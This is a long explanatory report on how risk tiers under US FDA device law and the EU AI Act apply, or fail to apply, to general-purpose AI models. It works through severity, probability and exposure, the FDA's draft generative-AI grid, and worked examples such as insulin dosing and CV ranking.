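# Governing general-purpose AI models with risk tiers based on use

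## Risk tiers, general-purpose models and who does what

Many regulators sort products into risk tiers, legal categories that impose stricter duties on products that could do more harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act does it for AI systems. Both schemes place a product largely by the use its maker declares for it, such as measuring temperature in the case of a thermometer. A general-purpose AI model can competently do many distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products, so it has no single use of this kind. It is therefore unclear which tier such a model belongs in, or whether a model can have a tier at all.

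The main argument for tiers is that checking a product before sale takes the maker's money and the regulator's time, and dental floss doesn't need as thorough a check as a pacemaker. In the US, the standard fee for reviewing a device in the highest class is $579,272 in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the trade guide *FDA Medical Device Classification*, and the maker pays for any clinical trials separately. The usual review of a middle-class device costs $26,067, and most devices in the lowest class need no review and have no fee. Tiers let a regulator save its most expensive checks for products whose failure would do the most damage. The likelihood of harm matters too, and the AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

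### The FDA's three classes

The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of medical device into three classes, according to the agency's *Classify Your Medical Device*. A device's class reflects how much control the agency thinks is needed for reasonable assurance that the device is safe and works.

Class I devices are subject only to what the FDA's *Regulatory Controls* calls general controls. The maker must register with the agency, list the device, follow good manufacturing practice and report injuries, unless the rule for that type of device exempts it. Dental floss is one of the FDA's examples. Makers can sell about three quarters of Class I devices without notifying the agency first.

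Class II devices, such as mercury thermometers, need more than general controls to be safe enough. The FDA understands them well enough to write further rules for them, such as performance standards, patient registries or special labelling. The maker usually files a notification called a 510(k) to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market.

Class III holds devices that support or sustain life, and devices with risks that the lighter controls cannot adequately reduce. The maker of a pacemaker, the standard example, needs premarket approval, which almost always requires clinical data on the device itself. Any type of device with no counterpart on the market before 1976 also starts in Class III by statute, whatever its actual risk. The maker of a new device of low or moderate risk can ask for a lower class through a "de novo" request.

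A medical device's class depends on its intended use as well as on the device itself. The FDA gives the example of a scalpel, which is intended to cut tissue. If the label adds "for making incisions in the cornea", the maker has stated a narrower indication, and the class depends on that too, even if the blade is the same.

The same scheme covers software, but only if it counts as a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists what a 2016 statute removed from the definition: software for hospital administration, for a healthy lifestyle unconnected with disease, for storing or displaying certain data, and some clinical decision support (software that helps clinicians prevent, diagnose or treat disease). A large area of software therefore sits below Class I, outside the FDA's classes. By June 2026 the agency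 had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them in Class II. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of a generative one among them. The nearest thing was a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, which received a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA in March 2026. That status speeds up review but does not permit sale.

### The AI Act's four tiers

The AI Act covers AI across the economy, including medicine. Its top tier consists of prohibited practices, of which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine. For example, the Act prohibits systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

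The next tier down, high-risk, is the strictest in which a product may still be sold. A system can enter it through either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III names sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, where software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is an example. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, including those on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I only if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law also requires a third-party conformity assessment, roughly a check by an independent body before sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stress that both conditions must hold, so plenty of AI inside regulated products is not high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern its data, keep logs, arrange for human oversight,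 enter the system in an EU database and give instructions to whoever uses it.

The transparency tier has much lighter duties. An ordinary chatbot falls here, and its provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else is minimal-risk and carries no tier-specific duties. A thermostat that learns a household's habits to save energy would normally be in this group, since the worst result of a fault is a cold room or a larger bill. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* include an estimate, made at the time of the original proposal, that 85% of AI systems would be minimal-risk.

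The newest prohibition fits oddly with the rest. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act to ban AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A "nudification" app is banned because making such images is its purpose. But the ban also covers a system never meant to make them, if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards against them. A general image generator can therefore be prohibited because of what it readily does, whereas the high-risk tier depends far more on what the provider declares.

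### Model, system and use

The four tiers apply to AI systems. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A system is the product a person works with, made up of the model, interface, instructions, data and limits. A use is what someone does with that product on a given occasion. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating systems by their risks and models by their capabilities.

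The Act also distinguishes the people and companies involved by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in professional activity. An end user is the person who interacts with the system. Different parties can hold these roles for the same model.

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it through a programming interface, which lets other firms' software send text to the model and get text back. The company is the provider of a general-purpose model. A medical software firm connects to the interface, adds its own instructions, a link to patient records and a screen for doctors, and sells the result under its own brand. That firm is the provider of a system (the Act's term is "downstream provider"), the hospital that buys it is the deployer, and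 the doctor is the end user. The patient has none of these roles but bears most of the harm if the output is wrong. Because the firm did not train the model, it cannot document it without help. If the system is high-risk, the Act therefore requires the firm and the model's developer to agree in writing on what information and technical access the firm will get.

A recruitment agency might instead subscribe to a general office assistant that runs on the same model and write a page of instructions telling it to score CVs. The agency looks like a deployer and probably considers itself one. But under the European Commission's draft guidelines, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on a provider's obligations. The agency could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without having written any code.

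The third customer is a person at home who opens the developer's own chat app. The developer is the provider of both the model and the system. The person is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity, and Article 3 defines no other role that fits. A hospital stands between the product and the patient, and can train staff, restrict what they use the tool for and notice when it goes wrong. The person at home has only the provider, so any protection has to come with the product.

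Supervision splits along similar lines. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, alone supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, with exceptions such as sectors that have their own supervisor. The AI Office would normally supervise the chat app, while national authorities would supervise the hospital and the agency.

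A system's tier depends heavily on its intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions that the provider declares in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. US medical device law has a similar concept called intended use, which the FDA judges from claims and circumstances.

### One assistant, four uses

Four people might use the same chat app, built on a general-purpose model, for different tasks. One asks it to make a wedding toast sound warmer. Another asks what the results of a blood test mean. A manager uploads forty job applications and asks for a ranking. The last has diabetes and asks how much insulin to take before dinner. If a company sold each of these functions as a separate product, the tiers would be roughly as follows.

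| Use | AI Act tier | FDA class |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a wedding toast | Transparency if it is a chatbot, otherwise minimal | None: not a medical device |
| Explaining a blood test | Transparency if it only gives general information; high-risk if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment | None for general information; probably Class II if it interprets a patient's results |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk, through Annex III | None: not a medical device |
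| Answering a question about an insulin dose | High-risk, through Annex I, if device law requires third-party assessment | Class II, possibly Class III |

The toast and the ranking are straightforward. The blood test is the hardest to place, because "explaining" it could mean telling any reader what haemoglobin is, as an encyclopaedia does, or suggesting anaemia from a particular patient's values, which is close to diagnosis and brings in medical device law. The European Commission points out that the AI Act builds on the classification in product law, which determines whether software is a medical device and how risky it is. In the United States, the maker could not rely on the exclusion for clinical decision support, because it covers recommendations to health professionals who can review the basis for them, and the reader here is a patient.

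Dosing insulin is clearly treatment, and a wrong dose can put someone in hospital within hours. Even so, software that does it would not necessarily be in Class III. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body, are in Class II, and dosing software with fixed, testable behaviour could plausibly join them. A generative model fits Class II less well because it may invent facts or perform differently from one setting to the next, and the FDA would have to believe that special controls could deal with those problems.

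The table shows four outcomes for a single product with one provider and one set of terms. They range from almost no duties to some of the heaviest in either system.

### When the duties start

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for systems that are high-risk through product law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates.

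The European Parliament and Council said this was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Most of the standards are still missing. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and in October 2026 the European Parliament's research service could point to only one finished standard, on quality management.

Other parts of the Act are already in force. The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and most transparency duties since August 2026. The ban on AI-made sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. So the provider of the toast-writing chatbot already has light duties under the Act. The provider of the CV-ranking product has another year before the high-risk rules apply. The makers of the two medical products have until August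 2028, though medical device law already applies to them.

A high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could last many years for a lift controller. Its length is harder to predict for an assistant whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months, because someone would first have to decide whether a new model is a significant design change.

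## How the severity of an error becomes a risk class

The severity of an error is how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output. A wrong insulin dose can kill, while a clumsy line in a wedding toast embarrasses the speaker, and this difference is the main reason the two uses fall in tiers far apart. Regulators turn severity into a risk class in several ways, which differ in what other factors they consider.

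### Severity, probability, exposure and reversibility

Severity is how bad an error is once someone has acted on it, so it doesn't depend on how often the error occurs. A chatbot that gets one insulin question in ten wrong can make errors just as severe as one that gets one in ten thousand wrong, though their probabilities of error differ. Severity also doesn't depend on exposure, the number of people who use the product. An overdose is just as bad for the patient whether the app has fifty users or fifty million.

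Reversibility is harder to separate from severity, because most people consider a permanent injury worse than a temporary one. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, at least for a while, whereas brain damage from very low blood sugar is permanent. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made reversibility part of severity for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. It put such software in Class III, the highest, if a decision based on the software could cause death or an irreversible decline in health. It put the software in Class IIb if the decision could cause a serious decline or lead to surgery, and in Class IIa otherwise.

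The AI Act's definition of risk, in Article 3(2), leaves open how to combine probability with severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, work through the candidates. The most obvious is expected risk, which multiplies the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible event, P(E) its probability and s(E) the severity of the harm. If there is a 30% chance of a harm of size 1,000 and a 70% chance of no harm, the expected risk is 300. But a catastrophic and very unlikely harm can score lower than a trivial and common one. A regulator can avoid this with what Gasiola and colleagues call a severity-first approach, sorting products by severity and estimating probabilities only for those above some threshold.

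The two methods can pick out different products. Suppose one tool has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a harm of size 10,000, and another has a 1 in 2 chance of causing a harm of size 1. Their expected risks are 0.1 and 0.5. A regulator who sets the threshold at an expected risk of 0.3 will regulate only the second tool. A regulator who first excludes every harm smaller than 1,000 will closely examine only the first.

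Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly puts the severity of harm before its likelihood. For example, it bans police from using live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, with some exceptions, however unlikely harm may be in a particular case. This is their interpretation, since the Act specifies no method. They also note that neither the European Commission's original impact assessment nor its 2025 guidelines included a way to calculate risk.

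Severity is hard to turn into a risk class partly because it has no natural unit. The Commission concluded in its impact assessment that nobody could put a monetary value on the Act's effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes do put a monetary value on such harms. One EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad. But it's hard to see what sum would correspond to an unfair trial. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of pricing them, and risk tiers are a coarse ranking of this kind.

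### A matrix for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published an influential ranking for medical software in 2014, based on what the software's output is for and the patient's condition. Software can inform a clinician's decisions by adding to the available information, drive them by guiding the next step, or itself treat or diagnose. The patient's condition can be non-serious, serious or critical, and it is critical if accurate and timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability.

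| What the output is for | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing clinical decisions | I | I | II |
| Driving clinical decisions | I | II | III |
| Treating or diagnosing | II | III | IV |

Category IV is the highest. The Forum meant the categories as a common vocabulary that national regulators could adapt, and they are separate from the FDA's classes, which also use Roman numerals. Software that diagnoses a stroke from a brain scan falls in Category IV because it diagnoses a critical condition. If it only moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue, it falls in Category III because it drives the decision without making the diagnosis. An app that charts a patient's hay fever symptoms for the doctor would be in Category I.

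The matrix does not include the software's error rate. This makes sense because the category helps determine how much evidence the maker must produce, and the error rate is a large part of that evidence. If makers could lower the category by asserting a low error rate, they would have less to prove about that rate.

Two more of the Forum's rules matter for chatbots. If lay people use software for a serious condition without professional support, the Forum treats the condition as critical. If the maker's description covers several conditions, the Forum assigns the software the highest category that applies to any of them. A chatbot described as able to diagnose anything would therefore be in Category IV because of its most dangerous use, even if most people asked it about hay fever.

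### A list with an exception

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that legislators considered serious enough to include. They ranked these uses in advance, so providers don't have to score anything themselves. An entry typically specifies a purpose and a setting, such as helping judges to interpret the law. A provider therefore starts by checking whether its product's purpose is on the list.

If it is, the provider can still turn to Article 6(3), which takes a listed system out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the Act's 2024 text, a system can qualify by meeting any one of four conditions:

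- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
- It detects departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's usual grading, without replacing the human assessment.
- It does preparatory work, such as translating documents that an official will then assess.

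A system that profiles people stays high-risk regardless of its other features. If the manager with forty job applications uses software to rank the applicants by how well they are likely to perform, that software is profiling them, so it can't qualify for the exception. Software that puts all forty CVs into the same layout could qualify for the exception, even if it uses the same model on the same files.

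Gasiola and colleagues describe the exception as a second step, in which a low probability of harm can take a system back out of the tier. This description fits the four conditions only loosely, because they mostly concern how much the output influences a human decision. A formatting tool, for example, could meet the first condition while making frequent mistakes. The provider itself assesses whether the exception applies and must document that assessment.

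The Commission can add a use to Annex III if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already there. Under the 2024 text, it must consider how many people the harm could affect and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. These factors matter much less when a provider classifies an individual product, because the provider mainly compares the product's purpose with the wording of the annex.

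### The FDA's two-axis grid

The newest of these schemes, which is specific to generative AI, comes from a discussion paper the FDA published on 18 August 2026. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* outlines a possible two-axis grid for rating what a device does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes both axes in detail.

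The activity axis has four levels of increasing independence. A function can give non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future heart attack or stroke. It can give information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care. It can act under a health professional's supervision or fully autonomously. The other axis is severity in the sense used above, the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, and ranges from limited to severe.

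The FDA's examples fall roughly as follows, according to Crowell & Moring and the consultancy Innolitics in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

| Function | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Gives information | Low |
| Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain | Gives information | High |
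| Advising how to adjust basal insulin | Gives information | High |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Takes action | Lower than for the stroke orders |
| Starting an order set for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke | Takes action | High |

Bad advice about poison ivy would probably mean a few more days of itching, but bad advice about chest pain could keep someone at home during a heart attack. An error with basal insulin, the long-acting background dose, can cause dangerously low blood sugar overnight. The order set, a prepared bundle of clinical instructions, is dangerous because clot-dissolving drugs can make a stroke much worse if the cause is bleeding. The chest pain and insulin functions only produce text, but both rank high for severity of consequences, so a maker couldn't call them low-risk just because a person makes the final decision.

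Makers often add a line such as "talk to your doctor", but the FDA notes that this may not make an output less directive. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency regards directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". If a chatbot tells a user that people with similar readings usually raise their evening dose by two units, and then adds the disclaimer, the user still has a number to act on, and the dose is due before they can see a doctor. If the disclaimer lowered the score, every maker would include it, and it would no longer distinguish safer products from more dangerous ones.

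A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on. Someone might ask what basal insulin is and, six messages later, be discussing tonight's dose. The FDA is considering whether to assess such products over realistic conversations, because rating each answer separately could miss this change.

Functions that patients use directly may score higher than the same functions used by clinicians because, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), patients may be less able to tell whether an output is reliable. The FDA has asked similar questions about generalists who use tools built for specialists. It may also score diagnostic tests and measurements higher, even though they don't direct anyone to act, because users often cannot check them.

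The FDA is considering putting the user's ability to spot a mistake on the grid's consequence axis, but this ability affects how likely someone is to rely on a wrong output, not how much harm follows if they do. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. On Lenz's reading, more autonomy means less oversight and so a higher probability of harm. The user's ability to check an answer would then fit better on the activity axis. The total score might be much the same, but a maker who wanted to reduce it would need to know which axis to work on.

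The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to presuming that patient-facing tools are riskier. The Chamber says risk depends on whether there are adequate safeguards between the output and a clinical decision. If a tool prepares questions for a patient's next appointment, a doctor is involved before any decision, but a tool that recommends changing a medication today may not have that safeguard. The objection is fair for the first kind of tool, but it does little to support a lower risk class for a general chatbot, because users can follow its advice at once with nobody checking it.

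### The status of the FDA's paper

The grid has no legal force. The FDA says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and does not address whether the agency has legal authority to adopt these ideas. The paper is a request for comments, and the comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency also doesn't map the grid to its existing Classes I, II and III, or specify how much scrutiny each region would bring. A maker could know that its insulin adviser belongs near the top of the consequence axis but not which class it is in. The FDA does suggest that a device's position on the grid could determine how much testing and monitoring it needs, including under a separate proposal to assess such devices somewhat as doctors are assessed.

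The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns against letting the FDA's grid become a new classification system by default. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because two makers could place similar products differently. It also worries that sharp jumps in duties between neighbouring regions of the grid would encourage makers to design around a boundary instead of reducing the risk. Any scheme with discrete classes can create the same incentive.

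The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported on 3 November that the agency planned to develop policy on the subject. This could take a while, because according to Covington, the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later.

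### Rare errors that reach many people

The schemes described so far rate a function mainly by what one wrong output could do to one person. This approach works less well for general-purpose models because so many people use them. Gasiola and colleagues show that the same product can look safe or dangerous depending on whether a regulator considers the chance that a particular interaction causes harm or the chance that at least one interaction causes harm in a year.

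Suppose a product gives ten million answers a year, and one answer in a million leads to a serious injury. The probability of harm from any single answer is 0.0001%. The expected number of injuries is ten a year, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one injury in a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99%. A provider could truthfully quote the probability per answer, and a regulator the probability per year.

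For severe errors, the number of users may not change the class much. Advice on insulin ranks high in the matrix and on the FDA's grid whether it has a hundred users or a hundred million. Mild errors are a bigger problem, because a scheme that considers severity first can screen them out before anyone counts them. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health very slightly but could do substantial harm together.

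Medical advice has a similar problem. If a chatbot wrongly sends someone with heartburn to an emergency department, that person loses an evening and perhaps some money. If it does this in 1% of ten million such conversations, and people follow the advice, it causes 100,000 unnecessary visits, and patients with real emergencies wait longer. The FDA is considering both sending too many people for care and sending too few. Hall Render lists unnecessary care, strain on resources, anxiety and declining trust as harms of sending too many, and delays as a harm of sending too few.

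There are good reasons not to make the number of users a direct factor in a risk class. A regulator usually assigns the class before sale, when nobody knows how popular the product will be. A product would also move up the tiers just by gaining customers, even though its benefits would grow with use too. Exposure seems easier to handle after launch, when the number of users can be measured. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. With a very popular product, though, monitoring may detect a rare error quickly but still too late for many of the people who received it. The AI Act also addresses large-scale risk at the level of the model, through separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

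### Putting a number on acceptable risk

None of these schemes sets a maximum acceptable error rate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) make this their main criticism of AI regulation in general. They argue that the AI Act, the main US risk management framework and China's rules all assume that someone can assess a system's risk before deployment, but that none defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or gives a way to verify it.

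Levy and Perl contrast this with aviation. Engineers assess how critical each function of an aircraft is, and this determines the acceptable probability of failure. For flight control, it is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. This method also starts with severity, but it produces a numerical limit that a manufacturer can fail to meet.

They propose something similar for AI. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test would then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate without access to its inner workings. The test makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the system becomes in a wrong answer. It uses the distribution of those scores to estimate how often such changes would cause an error. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance,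 the estimates were within 1% of the true values, which can be calculated exactly for these networks.

The method suits a classifier better than a chatbot. Levy and Perl demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, where "wrong" has a clear meaning. A chatbot's answer about insulin is harder to judge, because every sentence can be correct and the answer can still omit an important warning. The method also assumes that the confidence scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this doesn't always hold, for example when language models are given text with random typing errors.

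The case for fixed categories is that legislators have to decide in advance who bears which duties, often without the data to calculate a risk. Gasiola and colleagues accept that some classification is unavoidable unless every AI system is to face the same intervention. They explain that probability is hard to measure because a provider may have to go through billions of records or trace harms far downstream, and some of the worst events have never happened. They propose weighing a system's expected risk and the benefits of its purpose against what regulation would achieve and cost, then choosing the lowest tier that leaves an acceptable level of risk, though someone still has to decide what level is acceptable.

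They are particularly wary of letting companies do the calculation, because companies could engage in what they call "risk hacking". A provider that assigns zero probability to harms it has never observed has a reason to collect less data. A fixed list is harder to manipulate, because a company can't remove CV-ranking from Annex III by declining to study it. This protection is weaker under Article 6(3), where the provider assesses its own system.

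Regulators can combine fixed risk categories with numerical error limits, as aviation does. Legislators could keep the list of high-risk uses and have a technical body set a maximum error rate for each. This would be most practical for products with a narrow task, because Levy and Perl's first step requires the authority to define the range of inputs before it sets a failure rate. That range is hard to define for a general-purpose assistant, which accepts almost anything a person can type.

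## The argument that one model cannot carry one risk class

The case against giving a general-purpose model a single risk class rests on four premises:

1. A product's tier should match the stakes of its use, meaning how much harm an error could do there.
2. The duties that come with a tier fall mainly on whoever designs the product, before sale.
3. With a general-purpose model, the stakes depend on what each person does with it after sale.
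4. The designer can neither list those uses in advance nor confine people to the safe ones.

If all four hold, any single class will be too strict for most uses or too lax for some.

*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) made an early version of this argument while the EU was still negotiating the Act. It pointed out that the draft's high-risk duties assumed a system's purpose was set before the system was built. A provider had to design out foreseeable risks, use data that suited the people the system would assess, and achieve accuracy appropriate to the purpose. A developer who doesn't know the purpose can't do any of this properly.

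Proponents of this argument compare general-purpose models with geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams, which is manageable because the manufacturer knows where the fabric is going. A model developer would need different data and methods for each use from the start. That would defeat the point of a general model, and there are far too many uses to do this for all of them.

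*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes the difficulty as heterogeneity. AI models vary in design, including their architecture and training. They vary even more in use, and different uses create different problems. A language model can invent court cases when used for legal research, and the same model can cause quite different problems in social media that teenagers use. Two uses in the same tier may therefore need different checks. The provider of a CV-ranking tool should test it for discrimination, but that test would reveal very little about whether an insulin adviser gets the dose right.

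Older, task-specific AI was easier to regulate as a group. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all support decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency. The uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power behind it. Wang and colleagues argue that rules based on these properties are broad but shallow, because they leave out the details that make a particular use dangerous.

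### Four uses with invented numbers

Invented numbers for the wedding toast, the blood test, the job applicants and the insulin dose can show how large the mismatch might be. Suppose the chat app gives a wrong answer 5% of the time in each use, and each wrong answer causes the harm listed in the severity column, in arbitrary units.

| Use | Share of uses | Severity of an error | Expected harm per use | Share of total expected harm |
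|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a toast | 90% | 1 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Explaining a blood test | 8% | 100 | 5 | 28% |
| Ranking applicants | 1.9% | 500 | 25 | 33% |
| Answering an insulin question | 0.1% | 10,000 | 500 | 35% |

The expected harm averaged over all uses is:

0.05 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.08 × 100 + 0.019 × 500 + 0.001 × 10,000) = 1.42 units per use

Toasts make up 90% of the uses but about 3% of the expected harm, while insulin questions make up 0.1% of the uses and about 35% of the harm. A regulator who had to choose one risk class for the app could base it on the most common use, the worst use, the average across uses or the declared purpose.

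If the class follows the most common use, the app gets the light obligations that suit a toast, and about 97% of the expected harm comes from uses the class wasn't meant for. *Clarendon Marketing, Inc. v. United States*, a 1998 appeals court ruling available on FindLaw, explains a similar rule in US customs law. Customs officers class a product as motor fuel by its principal use, even if the importer proves that a particular shipment went to another use. The rule is tolerable in customs because a mistake only costs somebody money, and the dispute in that case was over 42 cents a barrel.

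If the class follows the worst use, the app must meet the duties that suit insulin dosing, and 99.9% of uses go through checks designed for the other 0.1%. EU device law does something similar. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) classifies a device that isn't meant mainly for one part of the body by its "most critical specified use", and if several rules fit, the strictest applies. But only the uses the manufacturer specifies count, and a typical device has few of them, so the extra burden is usually small. For a general assistant, it could be large enough that the provider blocks all medical questions, and the person with the blood test loses a useful explanation.

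The average doesn't describe any of the four uses. At 1.42 units, it is 28 times the expected harm of a toast and about 1/350 the expected harm of an insulin question. It also changes when people use the model differently. If insulin questions rose from 0.1% to 0.2% of uses and toasts fell by the same amount, the average would rise by 35% to 1.92 units, even though the model was the same.

If the risk class is based on the declared purpose, it depends on how the provider describes the product. A provider that calls its app a writing assistant gets the class for uses like writing toasts. If people still ask the app about insulin, the harm is the same as if the class were based on the most common use. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies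 to reduce their exposure to the AI Act. These exclusions reduce harm only if users obey them or providers enforce them.

Boine and Rolnick recount that EU governments considered several of these options while negotiating the Act in the Council of the EU. The Council's November 2021 text treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so selling one would not in itself have triggered any duties. In May 2022 the Council came close to the worst-use rule, proposing most of the high-risk duties for any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use, unless the provider had excluded all such uses in its instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers could simply add that exclusion. By November 2022 the Council had left the details to later legislation.

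This result depends on the numbers assumed in the example. If the app got only 0.5% of insulin questions wrong, those questions would account for about 5% of the expected harm instead of 35%. A provider can shrink the mismatch by making the dangerous uses more reliable, but it must first identify them.

### Harm that does not depend on the setting

Premise 1, that tiers should match the stakes of use, has wide support. Levy and Perl found that jurisdictions have converged on duties proportionate to potential harm, though they enforce them differently. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes an Australian interim report that favoured a risk-based scheme but acknowledged that such a scheme could miss context-specific harms and unpredictable harms from the most advanced models.

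Boine and Rolnick argue that harm depends on more than whether the setting is high-stakes. ChatGPT produced a false accusation of embezzlement against a US radio host, which could damage the host's reputation whatever the user was doing. In 2021, a chatbot on the companion app Replika endorsed a man's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, though companionship was not on the draft Act's list of high-risk uses.

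The risk also depends on the user. Coglianese and Crum observe that dicing a tomato is safe for an adult but can be very dangerous for a child. Similarly, an accomplished lawyer should notice when a model has invented a court case, while a prisoner without a lawyer probably won't.

Drafting a toast is still less dangerous than calculating an insulin dose, so use remains a good guide to the stakes. The examples are better evidence that some duties should apply whatever the use. If anything, they strengthen the argument against giving a model a single risk class, because a class that covers many uses must also cover many kinds of user.

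### Knives, computers and off-label drugs

Many older products also serve both trivial and critical ends. Coglianese and Crum start with the knife, which can open a letter, remove a tumour or kill someone. Governments restrict which knives people may carry in public, and airports keep knives out of aircraft cabins. Surgeons need a licence, hospitals count their instruments so that none stays inside a patient, and youth camps set minimum ages for using knives. Criminal law covers deliberate harm. None of this requires a single risk class for all knives. Device law does assign scalpels a class, but it applies only to blades sold for surgery.

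EU medical device law treats general software in much the same way. *Digital Health*, by the law firm CMS, quotes a recital of the EU device regulation that distinguishes software its maker specifically intends for a medical purpose from general-purpose software, "even when used in a healthcare setting". For example, a spreadsheet program doesn't become a medical device when a clinic uses it to calculate doses.

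Medicines are a closer comparison because regulators do check them before sale. They approve a drug for particular conditions, doses and patients, but doctors often prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. It makes up about 21% of medication use in the United States, according to an estimate in *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)*, and 55% to 80% of prescriptions for newborns in France. EU legislation doesn't forbid it, but *Off-label drugs in laryngology*, a consensus statement of the European Laryngological Society, warns doctors that they are fully responsible for any harm when they prescribe an unapproved drug, even if the patient consents.

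These comparisons weaken premise 2, that duties fall mainly on the designer before sale. Device law and the AI Act's high-risk tier work roughly this way, but legislators could put more of the duties on the people who decide how a model is used, as they do with knives. The risk class of the maker's model would then matter less.

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) argues that even a specialised medical model doesn't stay within its declared use. Its example is a tool that helps general practitioners decide which patients to refer for suspected lung cancer. A doctor uploads an X-ray and asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess. When the tool answers, it is doing a job whose risks the provider never assessed. The provider also struggles to rate the severity of findings the tool invents. Treating them all as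 the worst case makes the tool look unreliable overall, but ranking them low means accepting errors that could be dangerous.

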